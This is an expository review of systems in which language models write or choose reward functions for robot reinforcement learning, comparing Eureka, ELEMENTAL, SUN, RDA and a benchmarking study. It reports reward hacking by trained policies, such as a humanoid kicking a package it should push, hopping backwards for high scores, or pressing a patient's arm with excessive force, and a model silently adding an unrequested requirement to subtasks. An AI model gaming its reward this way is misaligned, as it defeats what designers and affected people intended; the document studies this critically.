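Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write rewards as code, and it established the method that most later systems build on. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one, keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task, and gives the model a record of how each term's value changed during training. The model uses this record to write the next batch.

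*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems, includes one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task. The model wrote eight rewards that all ran without errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Running without errors is evidently a poor indicator of a reward's quality, so the system has to train policies to judge it. This is still design by trial and error, and a person still supplies the task description and the measure of success.

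In ELEMENTAL (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024), a vision-language model writes the feature functions, and IRL fits their weights to a person's demonstration. The language model therefore doesn't have to set the weight on smooth movement, for example. But IRL has little evidence for the size of a penalty on something that nobody demonstrates, such as re-picking an onion.

*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the model may change. The model first describes the task in stages, using a fixed library of ten operations such as reaching a point, aligning two axes or closing the gripper. A conventional controller tries to carry out the stages in simulation, and a separate check tests whether it succeeded, for example by measuring how far a drawer has opened. The model revises its description until the controller has succeeded at least once and no attempt that fails the check counts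 as a success under the description. After that, the reward's components are fixed, and the model may adjust only their relative weights and two settings that limit how far learning can change the robot's initial policy.

Of 45 attempts to describe nine tasks, 29 passed immediately and 14 more passed after repairs. One common error was reversing the direction of an axis. The graduate students made a similar error when they rewarded an arm for moving away from a cabinet. Testing what a reward means before hours of training helps with language models too.

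The robot receives progress reward only when it beats its best score so far in the current stage. A robot that repeatedly approaches a drawer handle and retreats is therefore rewarded for approaching only once, and one that repeats a pick-place cycle within a stage receives no further progress reward after the first cycle.

In the main run, the complete system succeeded 82.0% of the time on average, compared with 12.9% for Eureka, and used about a quarter of the computing time. However, the *SUN* robot began by imitating the controller's successful runs, while Eureka's robot began from nothing, so this isn't a fair test of the two rewards. When trained from nothing with the *SUN* reward, the robot failed at every task, so Eureka's rewards were better on that comparison. Imitation alone reached 24.8%, and imitation followed by learning from a sparse reward reached 35.7%, so the *SUN* reward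 was useful once the robot could already do part of the task. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of letting the model set the weights. People still supplied the instruction, the videos of the objects and the library of operations.

### Watching the robot as well as counting successes

A success rate doesn't show how the robot succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, and pushing it to a goal while maintaining contact. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid kicked or threw the package to the goal.

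In RDA, a model breaks the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards for them. After each round of training, the model scores every subtask from videos of the robot and generates an explanation of what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the reward.

In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and used its hands only weakly. The model then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the robot receives a tenth of the movement reward. Miller and colleagues manually added a similar multiplier after their humanoid threw a ball.

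The instruction, however, doesn't mention hands. The model added that requirement when it wrote the subtasks, and the researchers then described leaning as a violation of the instruction. Most people would probably prefer the robot to use its hands, but the model made a choice that a designer would normally make, and a user who doesn't read the subtasks wouldn't know about it.

The table gives the average results on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. For *alignment*, GPT-4.1, a language model that can interpret images, rates how well videos of the robot match the instruction. *Success* is measured by the benchmark's own test.

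| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| People (dense reward) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| People (success only) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the dense reward on the humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 instead.)

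On the humanoid tasks, each automated method did better on the kind of measure it had used to choose rewards. RDA chose rewards using GPT-5's evaluations of the videos, and it did better than Eureka when GPT-4.1 evaluated the videos. Eureka chose rewards by task score and did better on success. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are both from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes, and no people rated the videos.

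Analyzing video of the robot seemed to help. On two representative tasks, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but barely changed alignment. RDA had trouble when an early subtask conflicted with a later one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring how to throw it.

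### What matters in the design loop

Each of these systems combines many choices, so a better overall result doesn't show which choices helped. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 published methods into one program so that researchers can change one choice at a time. Its main experiments compare six of these methods on up to 21 simulated tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, and one trained only four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. RDA did best on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than the rest.

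The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, by adding them to Eureka, RDA and a third method. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the policy from the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward, not the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success to rank the rewards
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

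With 30 comparisons, chance alone would make about one useless choice look helpful, so perhaps not all four would help again if the tests were repeated. The other 26 showed no clear benefit, even though many came from published methods or were the researchers' own ideas. These 26 included telling the model how to engineer rewards and showing it the simulator's source code.

Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 combinations of simple changes on four tasks. The result, ERA-U, came second in the overall ranking, ahead of all six published methods. A version that ranks rewards by the benchmark's true score instead of a model's judgement came first. The researchers call ERA-U unsupervised because it does not use the true score while designing a reward, but they did use true scores to choose between the 24 combinations. The order of the top two stayed the same when the researchers left out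 the tasks used for development.

More rounds of revision often added little. The researchers had Eureka write 16 rewards for each of ten manipulation tasks. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds. Feedback helped on the other three, which were harder. The researchers suspect that the gains shrink because most rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

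Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own. The researchers measured the difference on a scale where 0 means two rewards have the same best policies and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On the manipulation tasks, the rewards from three of the four methods stayed at about 0.2 throughout. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the difference fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The difference didn't predict performance either, so a reward can evidently train a good policy without resembling the one a benchmark's designers wrote.

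### A high score for hopping backwards

The benchmark rewards are imperfect too. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the robot had completed its task. For most clips, they also rated whether it had done so in the way they expected. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores on simple manipulation (0.78) but poorly on tasks where a robot assists a person (0.36) and on humanoid walking and crawling (0.26).

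Nine of the 67 humanoid policies in the sample earned at least 75% of the available benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was responsible, the researchers wrote policies by hand that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. In another task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

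A model that watches videos can't reliably catch this, because contact force is hard to see. When the robot did badly, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's ratings were, but when the robot succeeded, the model's average error was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. Methods such as RDA therefore get the least reliable guidance when choosing between good policies.

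The two human raters, both researchers on the project, also disagreed. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour before a program can search for a reward that produces it, and has to make sure the judge can see the relevant evidence. In this study, the model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. The researchers discovered the camera problem by watching the clips, then rendered them again.
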